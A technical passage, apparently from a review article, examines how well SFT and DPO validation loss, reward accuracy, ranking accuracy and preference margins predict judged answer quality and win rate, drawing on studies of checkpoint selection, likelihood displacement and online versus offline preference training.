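Both alternatives clearly beat validation loss, by 0.71 and 0.85 points in mathematics and by just over a point in commonsense. Neither clearly beat the final checkpoint, since the margins of error for those gains include zero. So the alternatives mostly helped by avoiding the worse checkpoints that validation loss selected.

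In mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the checkpoints chosen by number of correct answers by 0.32 points, but those chosen by loss by only 0.05, which could be chance. Noise from a small validation set therefore can't be the main reason that choosing by loss worked badly. This problem did not appear in a further analysis of 12 runs on school mathematics with 1,024 validation questions, where the checkpoint with the lowest loss was about as accurate as the last one.

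Chang and colleagues also show how easy it is to overstate the gain from choosing the best checkpoint. The checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half. Much of the apparent difference between checkpoints came from luck on particular questions. A developer who compares checkpoints by human ratings on 50 prompts, roughly as Zhou and colleagues did, faces the same risk.

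### Where loss does predict quality

In an earlier Baseten post, *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks*, O'Neill and Kirkby (2025) argue the opposite. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to write clinical notes. They trained each size on three amounts of data, from 1,293 to 4,673 examples, for a total of 15 models. A language model checked the notes using five pass-or-fail prompts, which the researchers had tuned to match the views of the customer's medical team.

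Final training loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the notes' average pass rate, and a drop of 0.1 in loss corresponded to a pass rate about 18.5 percentage points higher. Among models trained on the same amount of data, loss accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in pass rates. The overall correlation was almost the same with a second, stricter judge, which passed 9.5% of the notes on average, compared with 26.7% for the first judge.

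These figures are impressive, but each fit at a fixed amount of data has only five points, one for each model size. Larger models tend to have lower loss and also write better notes, so the fits may show little more than the effect of size, as with the four Llama 2 models in the previous section. The post also uses loss on the training data, which a model can lower by memorising examples, so held-out loss would have been a better test. O'Neill and Kirkby say that the relationship held for other customers, with up to a million examples, but give no figures. They also suggest that a judge whose scores do not follow the loss may not be measuring anything meaningful. That rule would make the correlation impossible to refute, because any judge whose scores did not follow the loss would be discarded.

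The 2026 Baseten study offers a better test because it removes the effect of model size. O'Neill and colleagues scored 224 versions of the two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained for one epoch with a different learning rate or batch size (the number of examples per training step). They measured how well validation loss ranked the versions by judged quality on each task, separately for each combination of base model and tuning method. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3 with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen3 with LoRA.

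So loss contains information about quality beyond model size. But some of these runs used learning rates far from the best one, and it is relatively easy to tell a badly trained model from a well-trained one. On two of the tasks, the eight fully fine-tuned Qwen3 versions had very similar losses, and the correlation between loss and quality was close to zero. A developer choosing among several reasonable versions is likely to be in that position.

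The way these datasets were made also favours validation loss as a measure of quality. A model drafted each example answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised it until it passed. The researchers later judged the results with the same kind of evaluation, so a model that imitated the examples closely would score well. O'Neill and colleagues name this as the main caveat to their study. There is no such guarantee when contractors write career advice, because the people who read it may want something other than what the contractors wrote.

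Loss before SFT can also predict results at the end of training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on records of human chess games, applied the same SFT method to all of them, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with known solutions. Validation loss in pretraining had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the share of puzzles solved after a small amount of reinforcement learning, and −0.99 after a large amount. It was a weaker predictor of performance after SFT alone. Versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

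In that study, the loss measured how well a model predicted ordinary games, so it reflected how much chess the model had learned. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct moves, which depend on that knowledge. No comparable evidence shows that pretraining loss predicts how much people will like a model's advice. Their preferences also depend on tone and judgement, and no program can check whether the advice is right.

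### When two losses are not comparable

These results support using validation loss to compare models that share a tokenizer, training data and answer format but differ in size, amount of pretraining, or the settings of a single epoch of SFT. They do not support using it to choose how many times to repeat the same examples. Using it to compare model families or datasets has further problems.

Different model families split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the 40-token answer from the first section the same total log-probability of −60, but the second model's tokenizer splits it into 50 tokens. Their losses per token are 1.50 and 1.20, even though both assign the answer the same probability. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss was a poor predictor of judged quality across families, with a correlation of only −0.35 among nine Qwen3 and Llama base models before any tuning.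 Within each family the correlation was negative on every dataset, but on some tasks the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size and still scored worse.

In the same study's one-epoch runs, the choice of dataset accounted for 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for at most 7% each. A model tuned on customer support may therefore have a much lower loss than one tuned on security reports simply because its reference answers are easier to predict. Using one shared validation set does not fully solve this problem. Ni and colleagues pretrained models on low-, medium- and high-quality text and tested them on the same web text. Better training data improved benchmark results, but the model trained on medium-quality data had the lowest validation loss.

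Preference tuning creates a similar mismatch because, by design, it moves a model away from the answers it learned to imitate. Suppose people prefer the other good answer in the first example to the reference, and tuning shifts model P's probabilities from 0.5 on each to 0.1 on the reference and 0.9 on the other. P now gives the preferred answer 90% of the time, but its SFT loss has risen from 0.693 to 2.303.

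## The DPO loss and the ranking of preference pairs

Although DPO's validation loss scores pairs instead of single reference answers, a fall in the loss often doesn't mean that the model is learning to give the preferred answer in each held-out pair the higher probability. The model can move a long way from the reference model towards the preferred answer and still rank the pair wrongly.

### How low the loss has to go

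Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−110) than the preferred one (−120). DPO training then lowers both log-probabilities.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −120 | −121 |
| Log-probability, rejected answer | −110 | −116 |
| Implicit reward, preferred answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answer | 0 | −0.6 |
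| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Probability of rejected answer divided by that of preferred answer | 22,026 | 148 |

This pair is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy, like the career-prompt pair in the first section. The loss has fallen by almost a third, but the rejected answer is still 148 times as probable as the preferred one.

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how low the loss must go to correct the ranking. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer:

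c = ln(π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))

In the example, c is 10. The DPO loss for the pair can then take the form

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) + c])

The tuned model ranks the pair correctly when ln(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) is zero or more. At zero, the loss is −ln σ(βc), and it falls as the log-ratio rises. So the ranking is correct if and only if

L_DPO ≤ −ln σ(βc)

This is Theorem 4.1 in the paper. In the example the threshold is −ln σ(1) = 0.313, well below the 0.474 that training reached.

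The theorem also applies when the reference model already ranks the preferred answer higher. If c is −10, the threshold is 1.313, so the loss could nearly double from its starting value and the ranking would still be correct. A falling loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking. Because validation loss averages over pairs with different thresholds, a given validation loss does not correspond to a particular ranking accuracy.

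Reward accuracy, by contrast, uses the same loss threshold for every pair. It counts a pair as correct when the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, which happens exactly when the pair's loss is below 0.693. Developers can mistake this measure for ranking accuracy because code often gives it a general name. For example, a listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it from the implicit rewards and calls it "dpo_pair_accuracy". This measure would count the pair above as correct.

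### What perfect training would achieve

Even a perfectly trained model would rank some pairs wrongly, because the DPO and RLHF objectives both hold the model close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues calculate how such a model would behave if people's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, the ideal model π* satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

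The ideal model's odds equal the reference model's odds times a factor that grows with the strength of the preference and shrinks as β rises. The ideal model ranks the pair correctly when α is greater than σ(βc), which also sets the loss threshold. The table shows both requirements for β = 0.1.

| c, the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Share of people who must prefer y_w for the ideal model to rank it first |
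|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

If 70% of people favor the preferred answer in the example, even the ideal model would make the rejected answer about 4.6 times as probable as the preferred one. The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the ideal model ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues call the difference between this and a real model's lower ranking accuracy the alignment gap.

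They measured this gap for four open preference-tuned models on Alpaca Farm, a dataset with four human votes on each pair. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, compared with a median idealized value of 99%. With log-probabilities divided by length, it ranked 54% correctly, compared with a median idealized value of 98%. Across the four models and both versions of the measure, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

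The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from these figures. The formula needs the true share of people who prefer an answer, and four votes give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 80%, all four voters will still agree 41% of the time. The researchers treated a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which makes the ideal model look better than it should.

They also calculated the idealized value for five settings of β, from 0.01 to 10, and reported the minimum, median and maximum. Zephyr's minimum of 90% seems inconsistent with the formula. With β at 10, a unanimous vote only doubles the preferred answer's odds, which would correct few rankings, so the idealized accuracy should be close to the 41.5% that Zephyr scored before DPO. With β at 0.1, a unanimous vote can overcome a log-ratio of 69, so a high idealized value is more plausible. A large gap probably exists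 at small β, but 57 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

### Rankings before and after DPO

The low ranking accuracies do not depend on any of these assumptions. Chen and colleagues tested 16 open models, including some without preference tuning, on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%, except on one synthetic dataset. The table compares two model families before and after DPO on Alpaca Farm and on the test split of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies in a conversation.

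| Model | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF, adjusted for length | Alpaca Farm | Alpaca Farm, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B, before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO changed none of these values by more than 1.5 points. But the models may have trained on quite different preference data, so the table doesn't show whether DPO corrects the rankings of the pairs it trains on.

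Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, three times each, and tracked samples of 1,000 training pairs. In their detailed results for Pythia, the loss fell steadily while the rankings barely changed. When validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only after much more training, when the model was already overfitting.

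These results show that the DPO loss is a poor guide to ranking accuracy. They do not show that the models write bad answers, because a good model should rank some pairs in the opposite order from their labels. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user who has been asking about VPN services thanks the assistant and decides to check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on how to compare services, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome."

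Pythia's reference log-ratio for this pair was 457.6 in favour of the short reply. At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse that ranking. The average loss on this pair after training was 3.05, so DPO had moved the model in the wrong direction. But even a model that nearly always gave advice here should assign a higher probability to "You're welcome." than to that exact paragraph, since it could word the advice in many ways.

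Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct are much longer than the easy ones. Length helps explain why many ranking accuracies are below 50%, but even after adjusting for length, accuracy on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm is only slightly better than chance.

### The case for measuring margins

Measures on stored pairs still have practical advantages. They take little compute, and the same weights give essentially the same result every time. They use no judge, so they avoid a judge's bias. If people labelled the pairs, the measures also compare the model with actual human choices, which a win rate judged by a language model does not.

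Many researchers report a margin, the difference between the two answers' scores, instead of only counting how many pairs the model ranks correctly. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes its preference margin as a deterministic check on win rates. This margin is the tuned model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. In the example at the start of this section, it is −121 − (−116) = −5. The reward margin, which appears in DPO training logs, is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, here +0.5. A model can therefore have a negative preference margin and a positive reward margin on the same pair.

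Imai and colleagues used preference margins to compare groups of people. One of their datasets, PRISM, records the age, gender, education and employment of more than 1,500 annotators. A model they tuned with ordinary DPO tended to have smaller margins on choices by people from under-represented education groups. An average over all pairs hid this difference because those groups contributed few comparisons. A win rate judged by GPT-4 would not reveal it either, because GPT-4's choices don't show what a particular group prefers.

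Length may account for some of the difference. If one group tends to prefer longer answers, its margins will be smaller because long answers have lower total probabilities. Comparing two models on the same pairs largely avoids this problem. Imai and colleagues did this on PRISM and found that their modified version of DPO had larger margins than ordinary DPO, averaged across groups. With Pythia 2.8B, it also raised the win rate over the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 51% to 60% or 62%, depending on the variant. They acknowledge that margins do not measure the quality of what a model writes.

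Margins are better suited to checking whether two training runs produced similar models. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of the training datasets matters by comparing models' preference margins on 512 fixed pairs. Changing the order altered the margins by at most twice as much as repeating the same training with a different random seed. Comparing freshly written answers would have added random variation from sampling.

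The same researchers picked the checkpoint with the largest share of validation pairs on which training had raised the preferred answer's log-probability per token relative to the rejected answer's. This measure is reward accuracy adjusted for length. However, to find out which datasets improved the answers, they scored the answers with three separate reward models. They did not test whether their rule for choosing checkpoints led to better answers.

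*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) tests more directly whether margins are a good way to choose a model. Tang tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for customer-service tasks, using 161 preference pairs and 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length. A simulated environment checked whether the model completed each task. The paper gives details for three of the 16 runs.

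| Training steps | Accuracy on pairs | Margin | Reward of preferred answers | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2.83 | +0.03 | Better results in airline, retail and banking |
| 150 | 91% | 3.93 | −0.28 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150, with a higher learning rate and lower β | 94% | 5.05 | −1.16 | Severe loss of ability in airline and retail |

A developer who selected for the largest margin or the highest accuracy would have picked the last model. Tang found that the sign of the preferred answers' implicit reward was a better guide. A negative reward means that tuning has made the preferred answers less probable, so a large margin can come entirely from making the rejected answers even less probable. The worked example also has a positive margin and a negative reward for the preferred answer.

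Tang's rule needs more testing before anyone relies on it. It comes from 16 runs of one model, and the best run's reward was barely above zero. The preference pairs came from the same tasks used to compare the runs. Success meant completing a task rather than giving an answer that people prefer. Still, the table shows that the margin can grow while performance declines seriously.

### Pairs unlike the training data

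A pair-level measure is more useful if it also works on pairs that differ from those in training. Researchers have studied this mainly by comparing DPO's implicit reward, used as a reward model, with a separate, explicit reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which uses the implicit reward to select training pairs, argues that this reward updates with the model during training and avoids the trouble explicit reward models have with unfamiliar data. Direct comparisons suggest instead that explicit reward models handle unfamiliar data better.

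In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, both were less accurate, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

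Because these datasets differ in several ways, Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test, they trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the same kind of prompts but used new answers from two versions of Llama 3. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. The second result matters most for preference tuning, since the model's own answers change during training.

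Even a 3% difference in accuracy can affect the final model. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which a model writes new answers, a reward model sorts them into preferred and rejected, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. The experiment covered one small model, and a language model judged the answers.

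The difference between the two rewards is surprising because they can share the same language model, training data and loss, and differ only in how they turn an answer into a score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude from theory and experiments that the implicit reward relies more on superficial features of individual tokens than an explicit reward model does. The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probability of each token, whereas an explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation. An implicit reward that has learned to favour one wording of good career advice may therefore give a lower score to the same advice in different words.

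A model with high reward accuracy can also misrank the pairs that matter most, those where one answer is clearly better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared versions of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the difference between two answers' UltraFeedback scores as the true strength of each preference. Three baseline versions had reward accuracies of 71% to 72%, but their reward margins had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.35 with the true strengths. A new version raised accuracy by about 8 points by getting more of the weak preferences right, although it got fewer of the strong ones right. Accuracy still rose because it counts a near-tie and a clear preference equally.

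### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to the reference model's. They saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during DPO training, had each one write 500 answers to prompts from the training data, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

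The loss on test data was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who trained until validation loss reached its minimum would have passed the checkpoint with the highest win rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the two stored answers further apart damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

They tested the reference model's role by multiplying c in the DPO loss by a number γ. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and higher values give the reference model more influence. They trained versions of Pythia with nine values of γ, from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when γ was 1.25 or more, which fits the idea that the two agree only while the model stays close to its starting point. Ordinary DPO falls just below that range, but the experiment used a small model, one dataset and a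 GPT-4 judge, so it cannot establish where the limit lies for current models.

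## Why results on stored pairs do not carry over to generated answers

Chen and colleagues saw the DPO loss keep improving as the win rate fell, and Zhang and Ranganath show that nothing in the loss rules this out. A model can lower its loss on stored pairs while writing more and more answers that appear in none of them. Even on freshly written answers, the loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict people's choices, not how often people choose the model's answers.

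### A lower loss with worse answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and everyone agrees that A is good, B is bad and C is even worse. The training data contain only the pair of A and B, with A preferred, and β is 1.

| | A (good) | B (bad) | C (worst, not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability, tuned model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
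| Tuned divided by reference | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Chance of beating an answer from the reference model | 80% | 40% | 10% |

When β is 1, the DPO loss on the pair depends only on the ratios for A and B. It falls from 0.693 to −ln(0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25)) = 0.288. The pair counts as correct under both reward accuracy and ranking accuracy.

The last row of the table gives the win rate. An answer of A beats B and C and ties with another A, so its chance against the reference model is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 80%. Weighting each answer by how often the tuned model writes it gives

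win rate = 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.34

Training has therefore lowered the win rate from 50% to 34%, because the model now writes the worst answer most of the time.

Every model that makes A three times as probable as B has the same loss on this pair, 0.288. But its win rate also depends on how often it writes C, and falls from 70% if it never does to close to 10% if it writes almost only C.

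Real datasets leave models the same freedom, since they cover a tiny share of the possible answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions infinitely many models reach the lowest possible loss while giving probability to answers outside the data. Contradictory labels are enough to cause this. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, a model that splits its answers evenly between A and B has the lowest loss, but so does a model that almost always writes C, as long as it gives A and B equal probability.

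### When the pairs are fresh

The problem in the first example would show up on newly generated pairs. If the reference model generated both answers in each pair, some pairs would include C, and the tuned model's average loss over pairs of different answers would be 1.19, well above the starting value of 0.693. If the tuned model generated both answers, C would appear more often and the loss would be 1.67.

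But pairs from the reference model are not always enough. Zhang and Ranganath describe a reference model that never writes the answer C. Its samples contain no pairs with C, so the loss on them can improve even while the tuned model moves most of its probability to C. Developers therefore have to draw pairs from the model being tuned and replace them as it changes.

Even then, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. In another of their examples, 90% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so 93% prefer A to C under the Bradley-Terry formula. Each pair contains one answer from the model under test and one from the reference model, and β is again 1.

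| | A | B | C | DPO loss on fresh pairs | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.686 | 51% |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 78% |

These losses and win rates follow from the paper's formulas. The paper itself reports losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for the two models, and these figures rank the models in the same order.

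Model 2 writes the best answer 80% of the time, but its loss is higher than before training. The loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict people's votes. Model 2 has made B so improbable that its rewards predict a vote of nearly 100% for A over B, but 10% of people prefer B. They also predict that almost everyone prefers C to B, when most people prefer B. These bad predictions greatly raise the loss but barely affect users, who would see B once in a thousand attempts.

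The implicit rewards correctly predict people's votes only if the model has reached the exact optimum of the DPO objective. Before that point, a lower loss can come with a lower win rate. The KL penalty in the underlying objective does not explain this mismatch, because Zhang and Ranganath also construct a model that has a lower loss than another despite having a lower win rate and a larger KL divergence from the reference model.

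### Where the lost probability goes

In the first example, DPO lowered the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.3, although A was the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so the probability that preferred answers lose goes to other answers.

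The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. For the career prompt, they might give the same five steps in different words. The displacement is catastrophic if they are much worse, as in the three-answer example.

Razin and colleagues produced both kinds with a simple task. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

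| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

In the first row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer, so the model's behaviour hardly changed. In the last row, a model trained to answer "No" instead of "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

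Razin and colleagues trace this to how similarly the model represents the two answers. For example, "No" and "Never" have similar vectors. DPO pushes the model towards one vector and away from the other, so their shared parts largely cancel out. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated token or one with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, they measure similarity with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H_w is the sum of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, then

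CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of H_w. Pairs with higher scores contributed more to displacement.

The effect can undo safety training. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss to keep the preferred answers probable.

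Some decline is normal, though. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO starts, so those answers resemble samples from the reference model itself. For such samples,

E[ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Any change to the model's distribution makes the right-hand side negative. A model that started this way can hardly improve without lowering the average log-probability of its preferred answers. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first rose as this average fell, and dropped only after it fell further.

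This makes it risky to use the sign of the preferred answers' reward as a general rule for choosing checkpoints. Tang found that a positive reward was a good indicator for agents that call software tools. The pairs used for those agents contained correct actions, and a correct action may have few equally good alternatives. A career question has many equally good answers, so a lower probability for one of them may do no harm.

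### Loss and win rate across training runs

The examples prove that a falling loss can accompany a falling win rate, but only experiments can show how common this is. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in log-ratios. IPO penalises any departure from a fixed target, while SLiC applies no penalty once the difference is large enough. They tested seven values of β for each method and model size, giving 63 combinations.

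GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out prompts, at four points during an epoch and at its end. For DPO and SLiC, loss and reward accuracy had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, reward accuracy had a weak positive relation to the win rate, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the researchers found no clear relation.

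Two features of the experiment may make the loss look like a somewhat worse measure than it is. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which would hide a modest correlation. The scale of the DPO loss also depends on β. A difference of 10 between two log-ratios gives a loss of 0.313 when β is 0.1 and 0.644 when β is 0.01, so losses at different values of β differ partly because of scale. Reward accuracy is not affected by this scaling, but it did no better.

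The timing of the peak matters more to someone deciding when to stop training. In most runs with a small β, which lets the model move far from the reference model, the win rate peaked after the first quarter of the epoch and then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest ones held up better. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO or SLiC. Longer summaries do not fully explain the decline, because the win rate also rose and then fell with a version of DPO that penalises length. The same rise and fall occurred with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF.

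*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause of the gap by varying where the pairs came from. The offline models trained on stored pairs. The online models wrote two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs picked the winner. Both used the IPO loss. A larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled the original data and judged the final answers in place of people.

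On four datasets, online training produced a higher peak win rate than offline training, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. But the offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly relative to the SFT model, while the online models stayed slightly below 50%. Among the offline models, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. Every method lowered the probability of the winning answers in the stored data, and offline training lowered it most.

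Better coverage of possible answers did not close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair generated in an online run, shuffled their order, and trained an offline model on them. This model saw the same answers as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Shuffling mattered because the pairs no longer reflected the model's current behaviour. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly outdated pairs are still useful.

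Higher-quality answers did not help much either. When a fully trained online model wrote both answers in each stored pair, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they resembled what the model would write at the start of training.

The online models also had a considerable advantage because the preference model labelled every new answer they wrote, whereas the offline models only received labels for answers that already existed. The preference model that supplied all the labels was also the judge, so a high win rate means agreement with that model, not with people. The evaluation used prompts from the training data.

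### Evidence from newer models

These models are small and old by current standards. The T5 family dates from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used T5 models with 770 million parameters. They repeated the main comparison with models of up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as model size increased.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, provide the closest replication on recent models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and compared the resulting models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model. In the table, a positive value in the second column means lower validation loss tended to go with better chat scores. The last column shows how much the chat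 benchmarks agreed with one another.

| Qwen3 size | Average rank correlation, low loss and chat scores | Average rank correlation between chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 8B | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 14B | 0.47 | 0.63 |

At three of the five model sizes, the loss correlated moderately with chat quality, which is more than Rafailov and colleagues found. But choosing the setting with the lowest loss was a poor way to find the best one. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting for chat quality and 1 is the worst, the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat quality.

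Mahadik and colleagues also checked whether the scale of β was responsible by ranking learning rates separately at each value of β. The correlation between low loss and the average of all eleven benchmarks, including seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across sizes. Each comparison covers only a few learning rates, so the extremes may be noise, but there is no sign that fixing β makes the loss reliable.

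The chat scores are only a stand-in for what people prefer. A second judge, from Google's Gemma family, graded the same answers. Its ranking of nine settings had a correlation of 0.90 or more with the first judge's at every model size except the smallest, 0.6 billion parameters, where the correlation was −0.27. The smallest models' answers may have been too similar to rank. The result at that size is therefore weak evidence about the loss, and the results at larger sizes are more persuasive.

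The study compared loss with quality in finished runs. It therefore replicates the weak link between the two across training settings, but it does not show whether a newer model's win rate also peaks after a quarter of an epoch.

### What fresh answers repair

Answers generated by the current model show which responses training has made more likely. If the model has started writing something bad that no stored pair contains, a judge who reads its answers will see it. Online training uses these answers to correct the model as it learns, which probably explains much of its advantage in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

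Applying the same measures to newly generated pairs is less useful. Tang and colleagues tested whether their models could classify pairs of the models' own answers, and found that the models did no better than chance at any point in training. This was true even of the online models, which wrote the better answers, so a developer who monitored reward accuracy on these pairs would have seen no progress.

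A fall in that accuracy can also be misleading. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tracked it during DPO on a model's own answers. As training went on, the preferred and rejected answers became nearly indistinguishable, and accuracy collapsed. This may happen because the model has learned to give consistently good answers, or because it has settled on one mediocre answer. Accuracy on the pairs is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the model's answers with another model's.

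Using fresh answers does not correct a flawed judge either. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online models' win rate eventually fell too, because they learned from a preference model that became less accurate as their answers moved away from its training data. A judge's win rate may also fail to reflect a loss of ability on tasks outside the comparison. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, therefore reports accuracy on standard benchmarks alongside the win rate over the SFT model.

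### Choosing a checkpoint

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, and the win rate is the natural choice. A developer would save several checkpoints within the first epoch, including some from its first quarter, and have each one answer the same held-out prompts. A judge would compare these answers with the reference model's, and the developer would keep the checkpoint whose answers the judge prefers most often.

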